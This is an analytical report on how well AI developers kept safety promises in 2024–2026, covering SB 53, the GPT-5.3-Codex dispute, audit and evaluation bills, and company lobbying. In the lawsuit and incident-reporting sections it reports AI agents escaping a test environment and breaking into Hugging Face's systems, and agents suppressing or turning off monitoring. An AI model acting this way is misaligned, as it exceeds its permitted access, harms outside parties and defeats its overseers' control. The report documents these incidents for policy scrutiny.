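But some of the yeses may be too generous. Wang and colleagues had to accept companies' documents as accurate, and they gave credit for a constructive step even when the company also did something that undermined it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

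The scores of zero on public reporting are harder to excuse, because a company can't privately keep a promise to publish something. Even OpenAI missed two of the seven indicators for that commitment, those on reporting its model's limitations and suitable uses.

Two of the weakest results were for securing model weights and reporting to the government, both of which SB 53 now covers. At the end of 2024, only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public safety information with the government, through agreements with the U.S. AI Safety Institute. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon scored zero on that indicator. The evidence for Anthropic's claim about existing practice was therefore stronger for Anthropic and OpenAI than for the other large American developers.

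### Where companies stood in 2026

The broadest recent scoring is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI. The institute's staff gathered public documents and survey answers on nine companies up to June 3, organized them under 37 indicators, and gave them to seven outside experts. The experts graded the companies in six areas, deciding for themselves which indicators mattered most, and the institute averaged the grades. No company got more than a C+.

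| Company | White House promises with public evidence, end of 2024 | Safety Index grade, July 2026 | Seoul promise to publish a safety framework, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ (2.66 out of 4.3) | Published, mostly in operation |
| OpenAI | 83% | C (2.28) | Published, partly in operation |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (Google) | C (2.01) | Published, partly in operation |
| Meta | 67% | D+ (1.32) | Published, mostly in operation |
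| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | Did not sign | D- (0.88) | Signed, but not published |
| Alibaba Cloud | Did not sign | D- (0.87) | Did not sign |
| xAI | Did not sign | F (0.65) | Published, partly in operation |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | F (0.47) | Did not sign |
| Mistral | Did not sign | F (0.33) | Signed, but not published |

The grades reflect how good the experts thought each company's practices were, not what share of its promises it kept. A company that promised very little could therefore keep every promise and still fail. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, which none of these companies had promised to do. The institute also acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful.

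The last column is better evidence about promises, because anyone can check whether a company has published a framework. In February 2025, when the frameworks were due, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that most of the sixteen original signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not fully kept the Seoul promise. Four more companies had signed by that spring, according to METR. Meta and xAI have since published fuller versions of their frameworks. Z.ai and Mistral still had no public framework in June 2026.

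Mistral may have a safety framework that the public can't see. It signed the EU's code of practice, which asks developers of systemic-risk models to write a framework and give it to the AI Office but doesn't always require them to publish it in full. That possibility is a good reason not to accuse Mistral of having no safety plan, but an unpublished framework wouldn't satisfy a promise to publish one.

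It is much harder to check whether a published framework is "mostly" or "partly" in operation, since companies largely judge this for themselves. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, outsiders have done little to test it because most frameworks are recent, companies publish little about how they apply them, and there are no standard audits.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, found many commitments in the frameworks so vague that it was hard to determine whether a company had kept them. The study scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, many of which came from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was about 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice in every area would have scored 54%, so the difficulty of the subject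 can't fully explain the low scores.

According to the Future of Life Institute's Safety Index survey, OpenAI had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident. SB 53 had required it to report critical safety incidents to California since January, so the survey answer probably describes OpenAI's voluntary policies. If so, the law added a duty that OpenAI had not set for itself, contrary to the claim that companies already did what the laws require.

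The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it. In a comment the Future of Life Institute published with the results, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist on the panel, said companies were planning to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

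Russell's description is harsher than the policies warrant. Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause but said it would keep its existing protections, and OpenAI attached conditions to its exception for careless rivals. But he is right that neither company now promises to stop every time its safeguards fall short.

### Whether companies have become more secretive

Stanford University's research center on large AI models, CRFM, helps run a yearly index of what companies disclose. The latest edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether a developer describes its training data, its model's size and the effects of its products. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41, or 40 according to the accompanying paper by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). IBM scored 95, while xAI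 and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

The drop exaggerates the decline in openness, because the researchers made several indicators harder to meet that year and added companies that disclose little. Companies' cooperation is a better measure. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a transparency report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Two of the nine companies scored in both years, Anthropic and Mistral, stopped preparing their own reports, so the researchers had to prepare them instead.

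Most of these indicators have little to do with catastrophic risk, and no company promised the White House to disclose where its training data came from. The index is more useful for showing how much companies differ. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritize it, because no strong incentive affects the whole industry. It is therefore risky to treat the most open developer's practices as evidence that the others don't need a law.

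### Safety reports that came late

Developers usually publish a safety report, called a system card or model card, when they release an important model. In 2025, several published these reports late or not at all.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on March 25, 2025, and published a model card on April 16. A Google executive told TechCrunch that the company considered the release experimental, had already tested the model for safety, and would publish the card once the model was generally available. That August, 60 British legislators signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google answered that it was keeping them and that outside testers, including the British government's AI Security Institute, had examined Gemini 2.5.

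If Google's account is right, it ran the tests on time and reported them late. That is much less serious than skipping them, but people who used the model in those three weeks could not tell which had happened. Calling the model "experimental" is also a weak excuse, because paying customers were already using it.

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 with no safety report, and published one in late August. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticized the release. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. xAI was also about three months late in finishing its safety framework, which it had published as a draft in February with a promise to complete it by May.

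OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying the model didn't need one because it wasn't a frontier model. The White House commitments applied only to models more powerful than the company's existing best, and OpenAI already had stronger models for difficult reasoning. OpenAI probably kept its promise as written, although customers might have expected a system card for any major new model.

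Some of these choices would be riskier now under SB 53, which since January 2026 has required large developers to publish their reports by the time they deploy a new frontier model. A company could still try Google's defense, because the law's definition of deployment excludes giving a model to outsiders mainly to develop or evaluate it. A court would probably be skeptical if those outsiders were paying subscribers.

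### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent accusation that a company had broken SB 53 came five weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the "high" risk level for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework, which meant OpenAI treated it as capable enough to help cause serious harm through hacking.

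The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that the company's framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. Such an omission would once have only embarrassed a company, but under SB 53 it could now lead to a fine.

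OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the framework required those safeguards only if a model both posed a high cybersecurity risk and had "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for extended periods. Its tests and internal safety advisers had found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model.

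Nathan Calvin of Encode said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him, and thought OpenAI should have followed its plan or changed it before the release. The Midas Project doubted that OpenAI could show the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes.

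OpenAI's reading of the rule makes some practical sense. A model that can hack but can't work alone for long has less opportunity to turn against its developer, so a company might reasonably reserve its most demanding safeguards for models that can do both. But OpenAI also wrote the rule, found it ambiguous when it became inconvenient, and explained its meaning in a document published with the product. Even if OpenAI was right about what it had intended, outsiders couldn't have relied on the framework to predict what the company would do.

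SB 53 makes an exception for good-faith statements about compliance, but not for a failure to follow the framework. If a court agreed with the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI could therefore be fined for the missing safeguards even if it had sincerely believed it didn't need them.

California's attorney general decides whether to bring such a case, and his office told Fortune it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. That left two readings of the same document and no ruling on which was correct. Later in 2026, OpenAI published a separate framework for its legal duties, so a similar dispute over the Preparedness Framework might no longer be a legal one.

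Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. He said a company only has to adopt a safety plan of its choice, describe it honestly and follow it until changing it. The dispute shows that even a self-written plan can be burdensome to follow when it interferes with a release.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

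In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be confined to a test environment escaped and broke into Hugging Face's systems. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the incident on November 16.

The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges in part that OpenAI misled the public by saying it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. It says OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment and, in the weeks before the break-in, missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

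Bonta calls OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceptive, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. He wants a judge to order the company to change its business practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. He also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations, Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*.

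OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. It said that since the break-in it had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, created a way to identify when agents act against its instructions, and worked constructively with Bonta's office. Bonta described the break-in as one of "80 known incidents" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

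OpenAI has a point about being singled out, since Anthropic has also reported that its agents broke into other companies' systems. But this doesn't answer the charge of deception, because many companies can have the same technical problem while only some of them assure the public it is under control. The charge is still only an allegation, and the court will have to decide what OpenAI promised, what its staff knew at the time and whether the assurances were misleading.

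Some of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI itself. Bonta cited the company's disclosure in early October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and turn off monitoring, and a research report a month later that found more capable models are harder to supervise. If courts treat such disclosures mainly as admissions, other developers may publish fewer of them. A judge could reduce that risk by giving OpenAI credit for reporting its failures.

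The title page of the complaint cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, both much older than SB 53. They let the state challenge OpenAI's public statements and its conduct as a whole, without proving that it departed from its own safety framework. They also allow a court to order changes, while SB 53 relies mainly on fines. General laws like these may be more useful than a law written for AI for enforcing promises that a company made outside its framework.

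### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 product launches. He announced his resignation in an essay in The Atlantic on October 3, 2026. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he wrote that AI companies weren't being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI rushed from one launch to the next, leaving too little room for care. He wanted AI developers to work with the rigor of a nuclear plant.

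Robinson mainly criticized how OpenAI learns from mistakes. The company releases a model, watches for problems and improves its safeguards, a method it calls "iterative deployment". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his objection that this method "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as systems become more capable. He cited the Hugging Face break-in as an example. A week later, he repeated in a radio interview that OpenAI's "culture is broken" (Simon, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026).

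OpenAI responded that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices. Its method also has a reasonable defense that Robinson doesn't fully answer. Developers can't foresee every way people will use a model, and releasing systems gradually lets them find problems while the damage is still small. This defense weakens as the damage from a single failure grows, and it never applied well to tests inside the company, which involved no customers.

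Robinson, who had written OpenAI's reports, complained that a company can produce such reports and still be careless. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI their highest score, and the Future of Life Institute ranked it first for risk assessment a few weeks before the break-in came to light. Both assessments relied mainly on documents. The institute acknowledges that this approach may undervalue safety culture because culture is hard to measure.

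Robinson's account is limited evidence because it is one former employee's view, and people who resign in protest are likely to be more critical than those who stay. OpenAI has also never hidden that it learns by releasing products. The account is therefore better evidence that OpenAI's promises were inadequate than that OpenAI broke them.

### What a law like SB 53 would expose

These cases include four different failures, and a law based on disclosure deals with some of them much better than others.

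| Gap | Example | Would SB 53 expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Never done | Z.ai and Mistral had published no framework by June 2026 | Yes for a missing document, if the law covers the company; often no for a missing practice |
| Done late | Google published its Gemini 2.5 Pro model card three weeks after release | Yes, because the report is due by deployment |
| Done but not shown | Some companies probably protect their model weights without describing how | Partly, because a company must describe its security but can redact details |
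| Promise rewritten | Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause in February 2026 | Yes, but the law allows the change |

Late reports are the easiest lapse to catch, since anyone can compare a report's date with the release date. The law also makes it harder for a large developer to say nothing about its security. It doesn't require Z.ai or Mistral to publish a framework unless they exceed its thresholds for computing power and revenue.

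SB 53 requires companies to justify changes to their frameworks, which helps to prevent them from quietly weakening their commitments. But it would have added little when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, because Anthropic explained that change anyway. The requirement may not cover promises that a company makes in a separate document.

The gap between words and actions is worst when a company claims to follow a safety practice but doesn't. Its framework and reports could look the same as an honest competitor's. SB 53 bans false statements and protects whistleblowers, which may help, but it doesn't provide for anyone to check companies' claims. What outsiders learn can therefore depend on a company's candor. The Future of Life Institute found that only OpenAI disclosed how outside testing related to its internal use of models, and OpenAI admitted that the testing had finished only after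 a period of broad internal use. Other companies may have done better or worse, but they didn't disclose when their testing took place.

Accidents can reveal a missing practice too, but the law's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers:

- stolen or altered model weights that lead to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury;
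- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

If agents break into another company's computers but hurt nobody and cause less than catastrophic damage, the developer has to report it only if the last category, which involves deception, applies. The developer makes that judgment first, and could honestly conclude that its agents were careless or overeager but not deceptive. A broader duty to report any unauthorized access to outside systems would remove most of the doubt about whether to report such incidents.

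The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex only because OpenAI had published both a fairly specific framework and a report on the model. If the framework had promised only "appropriate" safeguards for risky models, outsiders would have found it almost impossible to challenge the release.

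## Which outside checks companies accept and which they oppose

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the Illinois law that will require them to undergo a yearly outside audit. In July 2026, less than three weeks after Governor Pritzker signed it, the Massachusetts Senate passed a bill with a similar audit and a second, more intrusive check. The two companies took different positions on that bill. Comparing the two measures helps show which checks companies resist.

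### The audit in Illinois

From January 1, 2028, a large frontier developer in Illinois must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance each year. A company that crosses the revenue threshold after that date has 90 days to comply. Levi and colleagues explain that the auditor also assesses the company's internal controls for ensuring compliance, and that the attorney general can seek a penalty from a company that doesn't get audited at all.

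The law requires a company to follow its own safety framework, so the auditor mostly checks whether the company followed it. Suppose a framework requires staff to test every new model for biological risks and a named executive to approve the results before release. The auditor would look for the test, the approval and the dates, but would not have to ask whether the test was hard enough or whether the executive should have approved the model.

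A vague framework leaves even less to check. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026), which supports the law, gives the example of a company that writes "we may also solicit external expert input", a promise the company can keep without consulting anyone.

The trade groups objected that the audit was premature because no accepted standards or certified auditors existed. This objection is weaker against a compliance audit than it would be against an independent evaluation, because auditors in other fields already know how to check whether a company followed a written procedure, even if they would need help understanding the procedure.

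### New York's missing audit clause

New York's RAISE Act only requires a developer to describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, as the forum post *Solving The RAISE Act Like a (fictional) New York Detective* points out. The Act doesn't require an audit, so a developer that uses no third parties could presumably say so and comply.

It is less clear how the audit requirement disappeared. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, the legislature passed a requirement like Illinois's, which was then removed during months of negotiations "featuring heavy industry influence." But the sponsors may have dropped it from an earlier draft, before the legislature voted in June 2025, in which case the changes Governor Hochul negotiated afterward can't have removed it. Its absence is therefore poor evidence of what companies won from Hochul.

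### What Massachusetts would add

The Massachusetts provisions are part of an economic development bill. Senator Rush proposed the outside checks on July 23 in an amendment, the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), and the Senate passed its version of the bill the next day. Rush's text would require a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois, but starting in 2027. It also adds two other duties.

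The first is a public risk report, which a large developer would have to update at least every 180 days. The report would assess the catastrophic risks from the developer's released models and from any substantially more capable models that it uses only internally. It would have to give enough evidence and reasoning for a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion about the risk.

The second is an independent evaluation at least every 120 days. The evaluator would assess for itself each type of catastrophic risk and whether the models could automate AI research. It would also review the company's latest risk report, judge whether the redactions were appropriate and say whether it disagreed with any claims. The evaluator, rather than the company, would publish the public version of the evaluation.

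A company could need evaluations more often than the 120-day limit suggests, because it would have to engage an evaluator within 30 days of publishing each risk report. If it published reports 180 days apart, those evaluations would be at least 150 days apart, so it would need another in between, for a total of about four a year. If it published reports every 120 days, it could need only about three.

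| | Illinois SB 315 | Massachusetts amendment as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly compliance audit | From 2028 | From 2027 |
| Independent evaluation | None | At least every 120 days, from 2027 |
| What the outsider judges | Whether the company followed the law and its own framework | The same, and separately how dangerous the models are |
| Who publishes the findings | The company | The company publishes the audit; the evaluator publishes the evaluation |

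Neither bill gives the outside evaluator power to stop a release. Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, reports that Massachusetts couldn't use the evaluations to halt AI development. A critical evaluation wouldn't by itself put the company in breach of Rush's amendment, which only requires the company to hire the evaluator, provide access, answer reasonable questions and link to the report.

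### OpenAI's reasons for objecting

OpenAI wrote to Massachusetts lawmakers on August 18 and 19 and asked them to copy Illinois instead. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* quotes OpenAI's warning that "fragmented oversight" across the country would be an "unhappy result".

Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy work, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection that checks the brake lights and windshield wipers. He told Ryan that the Massachusetts evaluations would be more like taking apart and rebuilding the engine every few months.

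The comparison to a car inspection is fair about how intrusive an evaluation would be, but it makes the Illinois audit sound stricter than it is. A car inspector tests the brake lights against a government standard, whereas an Illinois auditor checks whether a company followed its own safety plan, which the company can write so that it hardly mentions a major risk.

OpenAI also warned that the evaluations would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people from the risks that worried lawmakers. Rush's amendment does not require a company to wait for an evaluator before releasing a model. The evaluations could still delay a release if the specialists who answer an evaluator's questions also prepare the release, or if a company holds a model back to avoid a bad report. These delays would probably be much shorter than those under a law that required approval in advance.

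OpenAI has a better argument for preferring federal testing. On July 15, 2026, Chris Lehane wrote in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that every state law should include independent audits, but that states shouldn't have to conduct "highly technical reviews", which he thought federal experts with access to classified systems could do better. To judge how much a model would help someone build a nuclear weapon, for example, an evaluator may need classified information that a state can't provide.

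Massachusetts would leave the testing to private evaluators, though, so state officials would need only enough expertise to write standards for evaluators' qualifications. That is difficult, but easier than testing the models. The evaluators could hire people with security clearances, or leave the classified questions to the federal government and test for everything else.

On September 9, Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI had supported "independent audits" in the Massachusetts legislation. This probably wasn't a reversal, because the bill contains both an audit and an evaluation, and OpenAI could support the first and oppose the second. In the same essay, Lehane said the company preferred independent technical assessments "to be required at the federal level".

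OpenAI's next endorsement fits the same distinction. On September 15, Lehane backed the audit proposal in the FRONTIER Act, the first time the company had supported a federal requirement for outside assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026) describes the proposal as a yearly "independent compliance audit".

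### Anthropic's support and Google's opposition

According to Ryan, Anthropic called the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". This was a considerable change from August 2024, when Anthropic worried about SB 1047's mandatory audits, partly because a state agency could set binding requirements for auditors. Rush's amendment would have the Massachusetts attorney general publish standards for evaluators and consider licensing them.

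Anthropic may have become more willing to be checked, but it also has a commercial reason to support the bill, which would cost it less than it would cost some rivals. Anthropic already publishes regular risk reports under its February 2026 policy, and the amendment would make other large developers write similar ones. Anthropic would still have to accept evaluators who could publicly contradict it.

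The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported that Google also opposed the provision. According to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026), Google objected that both the results and compliance are uncertain because no testing standards exist yet.

Google is right about the results, because two honest evaluators could use different tests and disagree about how dangerous a model is. The amendment's timetable makes this worse. Evaluations would start on January 1, 2027, but the attorney general would have up to a year after the act took effect to develop the plan that includes the standards for evaluators. Legislators could fix the timetable by delaying the first evaluations until the standards are ready.

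Google's worry about compliance is less persuasive. Rush's amendment sets no score that a model must reach, so a company could comply even if an evaluator thought its model was dangerous. The larger risk to the company is that a poorly trained evaluator could publish an alarming but mistaken report. The amendment doesn't give the company a formal right to correct errors before publication, though the company would have up to 30 days between receiving a report and its publication.

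### The bill in December 2026

The Massachusetts bill may expire before anyone has to comply with it. Mendelsohn (2026) reports in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* that the House voted 148 to 2 on July 8 for a version with no rules for frontier AI. The Senate replaced that text with its own, and on July 30 each chamber appointed three members to negotiate a compromise. They were still negotiating on December 3.

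The session ends on January 5, 2027, and any bill that hasn't reached Governor Maura Healey by then will die. *Lower your expectations* (Lisinski, 2026) reports that Michael Moran, the House majority leader, said in November that he didn't expect the legislature to finish all 13 bills then in negotiations. Healey's economic development proposal didn't include the AI rules, so the rules need her agreement as well as the House's.

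The evaluations provision could easily fail because of a dispute over taxes rather than company lobbying. Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026) reports that the Senate also attached to the same bill a controversial change to a tax rebate law that voters had approved.

### What an outside checker needs

A compliance auditor and an independent evaluator both need access, expertise, good security and independence, but they need them for different work.

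| | Compliance audit | Independent evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Test records, security logs, unredacted documents and staff | The models themselves, enough computing power to test them, and details of the safeguards |
| Expertise | Auditing, with enough AI knowledge to understand the records | Machine learning, plus subjects such as biology and hacking |
| Security | Must protect confidential documents | Must also protect the models and any dangerous abilities the tests uncover |
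| Independence | Must be willing to report a broken rule | Must be willing to publish a judgment that the company disputes |

Access to the public version of a model isn't always enough for an evaluation. A developer trains its models to refuse dangerous requests, so an evaluator who asks the public version for help with a biological weapon mostly learns how well the refusals work. To find out what a thief could do with the model after removing its safeguards, the evaluator needs a version without them. Rush's amendment provides access to the company's "most capable frontier models" and everything else "reasonably necessary", but doesn't mention versions without safeguards. A company and an evaluator could spend much of the 120 days arguing about whether the amendment covers them.

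Massachusetts would let a company impose the same security restrictions as Illinois, such as limits on copying. These restrictions are sensible for protecting documents during an audit, but they could hamper an evaluator who must run thousands of tests, compare the results over several weeks and explain them to the public. How much they would interfere depends on what "reasonable" security means in practice.

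Expertise may be hardest to find, because the people who know how to test a frontier model often work for a developer, used to work for one or hope to. Rush's amendment would make evaluators disclose their funding and their other recent work for the company. It would also let a developer hire several evaluators for different risks, which is useful because a biologist may know little about cyberattacks.

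### Why it matters who pays

Most proposals let the company choose and pay its outside auditor, who may then lose the client by reporting problems. Suppose, hypothetically, that an auditor expects to earn $10 million in profit from a developer over the next five years, and a critical report would raise the chance of losing that work by 40 percentage points. An honest report then costs the auditor $4 million on average. If the state re-checks one audit in five and catches every false report among them, the penalty for lying would have to exceed $20 million to outweigh that loss. The problem is likely to be serious in AI, where an auditor may have only five or six possible large customers.

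If somebody other than the company chooses the auditor, the $4 million loss disappears and a much smaller penalty is enough.

The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this idea in the Indian state of Gujarat, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat already required certain polluting factories to get a yearly environmental audit, and each factory hired and paid its own auditor. Over two years, the economists worked with the state's pollution regulator on an experiment with 473 factories. About half of them, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the rest, the experiment changed several things together:

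- the regulator assigned auditors to factories at random;
- a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee;
- independent technical staff repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their measurements were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit, as one would expect if auditors were choosing numbers that let their clients pass.

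The new rules made auditors about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from using better auditors. Factories under the new system also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

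The experiment is strong evidence that letting a company choose and pay its auditor can corrupt an audit, and that a regulator can largely fix the problem. It introduced most of the changes together, so it doesn't show which mattered most.

The results probably apply better to compliance audits of AI companies than to independent evaluations. A second auditor can check whether a company ran a test on the day it claimed, just as a second inspector can measure the smoke from the same chimney. It is harder to tell whether an evaluator who calls a model safe is dishonest or reads the evidence differently. The factories also had a regulator that could punish them severely or close them, so honest reports about AI models may change companies' behavior less if the state can't act on them.

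### How many of these protections the AI laws have

None of the state proposals contains the whole Gujarat system.

| | Gujarat experiment | Illinois SB 315 | Massachusetts amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor or evaluator | The regulator, at random | The company | The company |
| Who pays | A central fund | The company | The company, unless the state arranges other funding |
| Random re-checks | Yes | Not required | Not required |
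| Other protections | Bonuses for accuracy in the second year | The auditor must be independent and competent | Payment can't depend on the result; the state may publish ratings of evaluators |

Massachusetts comes closest, because its amendment would require the attorney general to try to provide public money or arrange a shared fund, if the legislature appropriated the money. The amendment also bars evaluators from depending financially on the developer, but doesn't say how much of their income would count as dependence. A specialist firm with three large clients could easily get a third of its revenue from each.

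The ratings could partly substitute for random re-checks. The attorney general could lower the rating of an evaluator that repeatedly missed serious problems, and investors might then give less weight to its reports. But the amendment allows ratings to be based partly on feedback from developers, so evaluators might also receive lower ratings for being strict.

Two California bills would instead regulate those who do the checking. SB 813 would set up a process for designating qualified, independent organizations to assess AI risks. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and meet rules on independence, transparency and accountability. OpenAI endorsed both bills on September 9, when they had passed the legislature and were awaiting Governor Newsom's decision.

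Lehane said OpenAI hadn't previously endorsed some of the four California bills it backed that day, and had reconsidered after a recent jump in AI capabilities. He still wanted the federal government to be responsible for technical assessments, but thought SB 813 could help build the system those assessments would need. He said the bill would designate assessors. That wouldn't in itself require developers to hire one, so OpenAI's support for the bill is compatible with its opposition to the evaluations in Massachusetts.

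Bills like these could partly address the trade groups' complaint that qualified auditors don't exist. They do less about the conflict of interest created when companies hire their own auditors. A registered auditor can still lose a client by being honest, although the risk of losing its registration gives it some reason not to lie.

*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared five developers' policy proposals and found that Anthropic gave the most detail on keeping assessors independent, including random assignment. Of the five, its proposals came closest to the Gujarat system. But the federal bill Anthropic circulated in Congress would have let evaluators certify themselves and take payment from the developers they checked, so it's unclear how hard the company would fight for random assignment.

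Random assignment would be harder in AI than it was in Gujarat, because a developer might reasonably refuse an evaluator who had just worked for a competitor, and few evaluators can test for every kind of risk. A regulator could solve most of these problems by vetting a small pool of firms for each risk, letting the developer object to specific conflicts of interest, and choosing at random from the remaining firms.

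### Who gets to set the standard

Google accepts some audits. Its policy paper, according to Pielemeier and colleagues, proposes yearly audits by established audit firms. Initially, the auditors would mainly check that each company had followed its own procedures. The proposal gives audited companies three procedural protections. Google also proposes an industry-funded organization under government supervision. Developers would certify their own compliance to this organization before releasing a much more capable model.

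Because of the word "initially," Google could argue that audits should become more demanding as testing standards improve, which would be consistent with its objection to Massachusetts. But if companies help decide when the standards are good enough, the initial stage could last a long time.

Meta's main policy statement, an essay by Mark Zuckerberg, doesn't mention external audits. In it, Zuckerberg rejects government review before release and warns that delaying a model "even by a month" could lose America its lead. Meta would instead give the government partly trained models and the help of its technical staff while training continues. Officials might learn a great deal about a model this way, but the public would learn nothing unless the government published its findings. The omission of audits doesn't mean Meta refuses them, since Zuckerberg drafted the September White House accord,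 in which the companies promised to hire outside auditors.

| Company | Compliance audits | Independent evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Endorsed SB 315 | Supports the Massachusetts provision |
| OpenAI | Endorsed SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act's audit | Opposed the Massachusetts provision; wants federal rules |
| Google | Proposes yearly audits of a company's own process | Opposed the Massachusetts provision, citing a lack of standards |
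| Meta | Promised to hire an auditor; essay doesn't mention audits | Offers the government early access to models instead |

OpenAI and Google accept an outsider who checks whether a company followed its own plan, but object when a state has an outsider decide whether the plan was good enough. The dividing line in the fight over SB 1047 was similar. A refusal to let any outsider in does not easily explain these positions, because OpenAI accepted a yearly audit that trade groups called premature. A company that feared inspection above all would have joined the trade groups in objecting.

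The companies may have reasons to object besides control over the standard. The Massachusetts evaluations are also more frequent than the Illinois audit, need deeper access and would start sooner, and a company might object to only one of these features. If OpenAI's main concern were frequency, it could have offered to accept one evaluation a year. Instead, it asked Massachusetts to copy Illinois, which would remove the evaluations entirely.

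Its preference for federal rules may still be sincere. Congress could test this with a bill that requires evaluations under federal standards, lets the government choose the evaluators and publishes their findings. A company that objected in Massachusetts only because the rules came from a state, or because standards were missing, would have little reason to oppose such a bill.

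## Why several companies asked for binding rules in 2026

In 2025 OpenAI, Google and Meta wanted the federal government to override state AI laws. By September 2026 OpenAI was asking Congress for mandatory safety requirements, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI favored slowing AI development. If companies had opposed earlier laws because of bad drafting, the burden of being checked, competition or a wish to avoid regulation, at least one of those reasons should have weakened by then.

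### OpenAI's reversal

On August 21, 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen its AI law, SB 53. It was the first major developer to seek changes to the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. A year earlier, OpenAI had asked the state to count participation in other schemes as compliance, and it supported SB 53 only after Governor Newsom signed it. Nathan Calvin of Encode welcomed the new request but found OpenAI's claim to have supported the law "a little funny".

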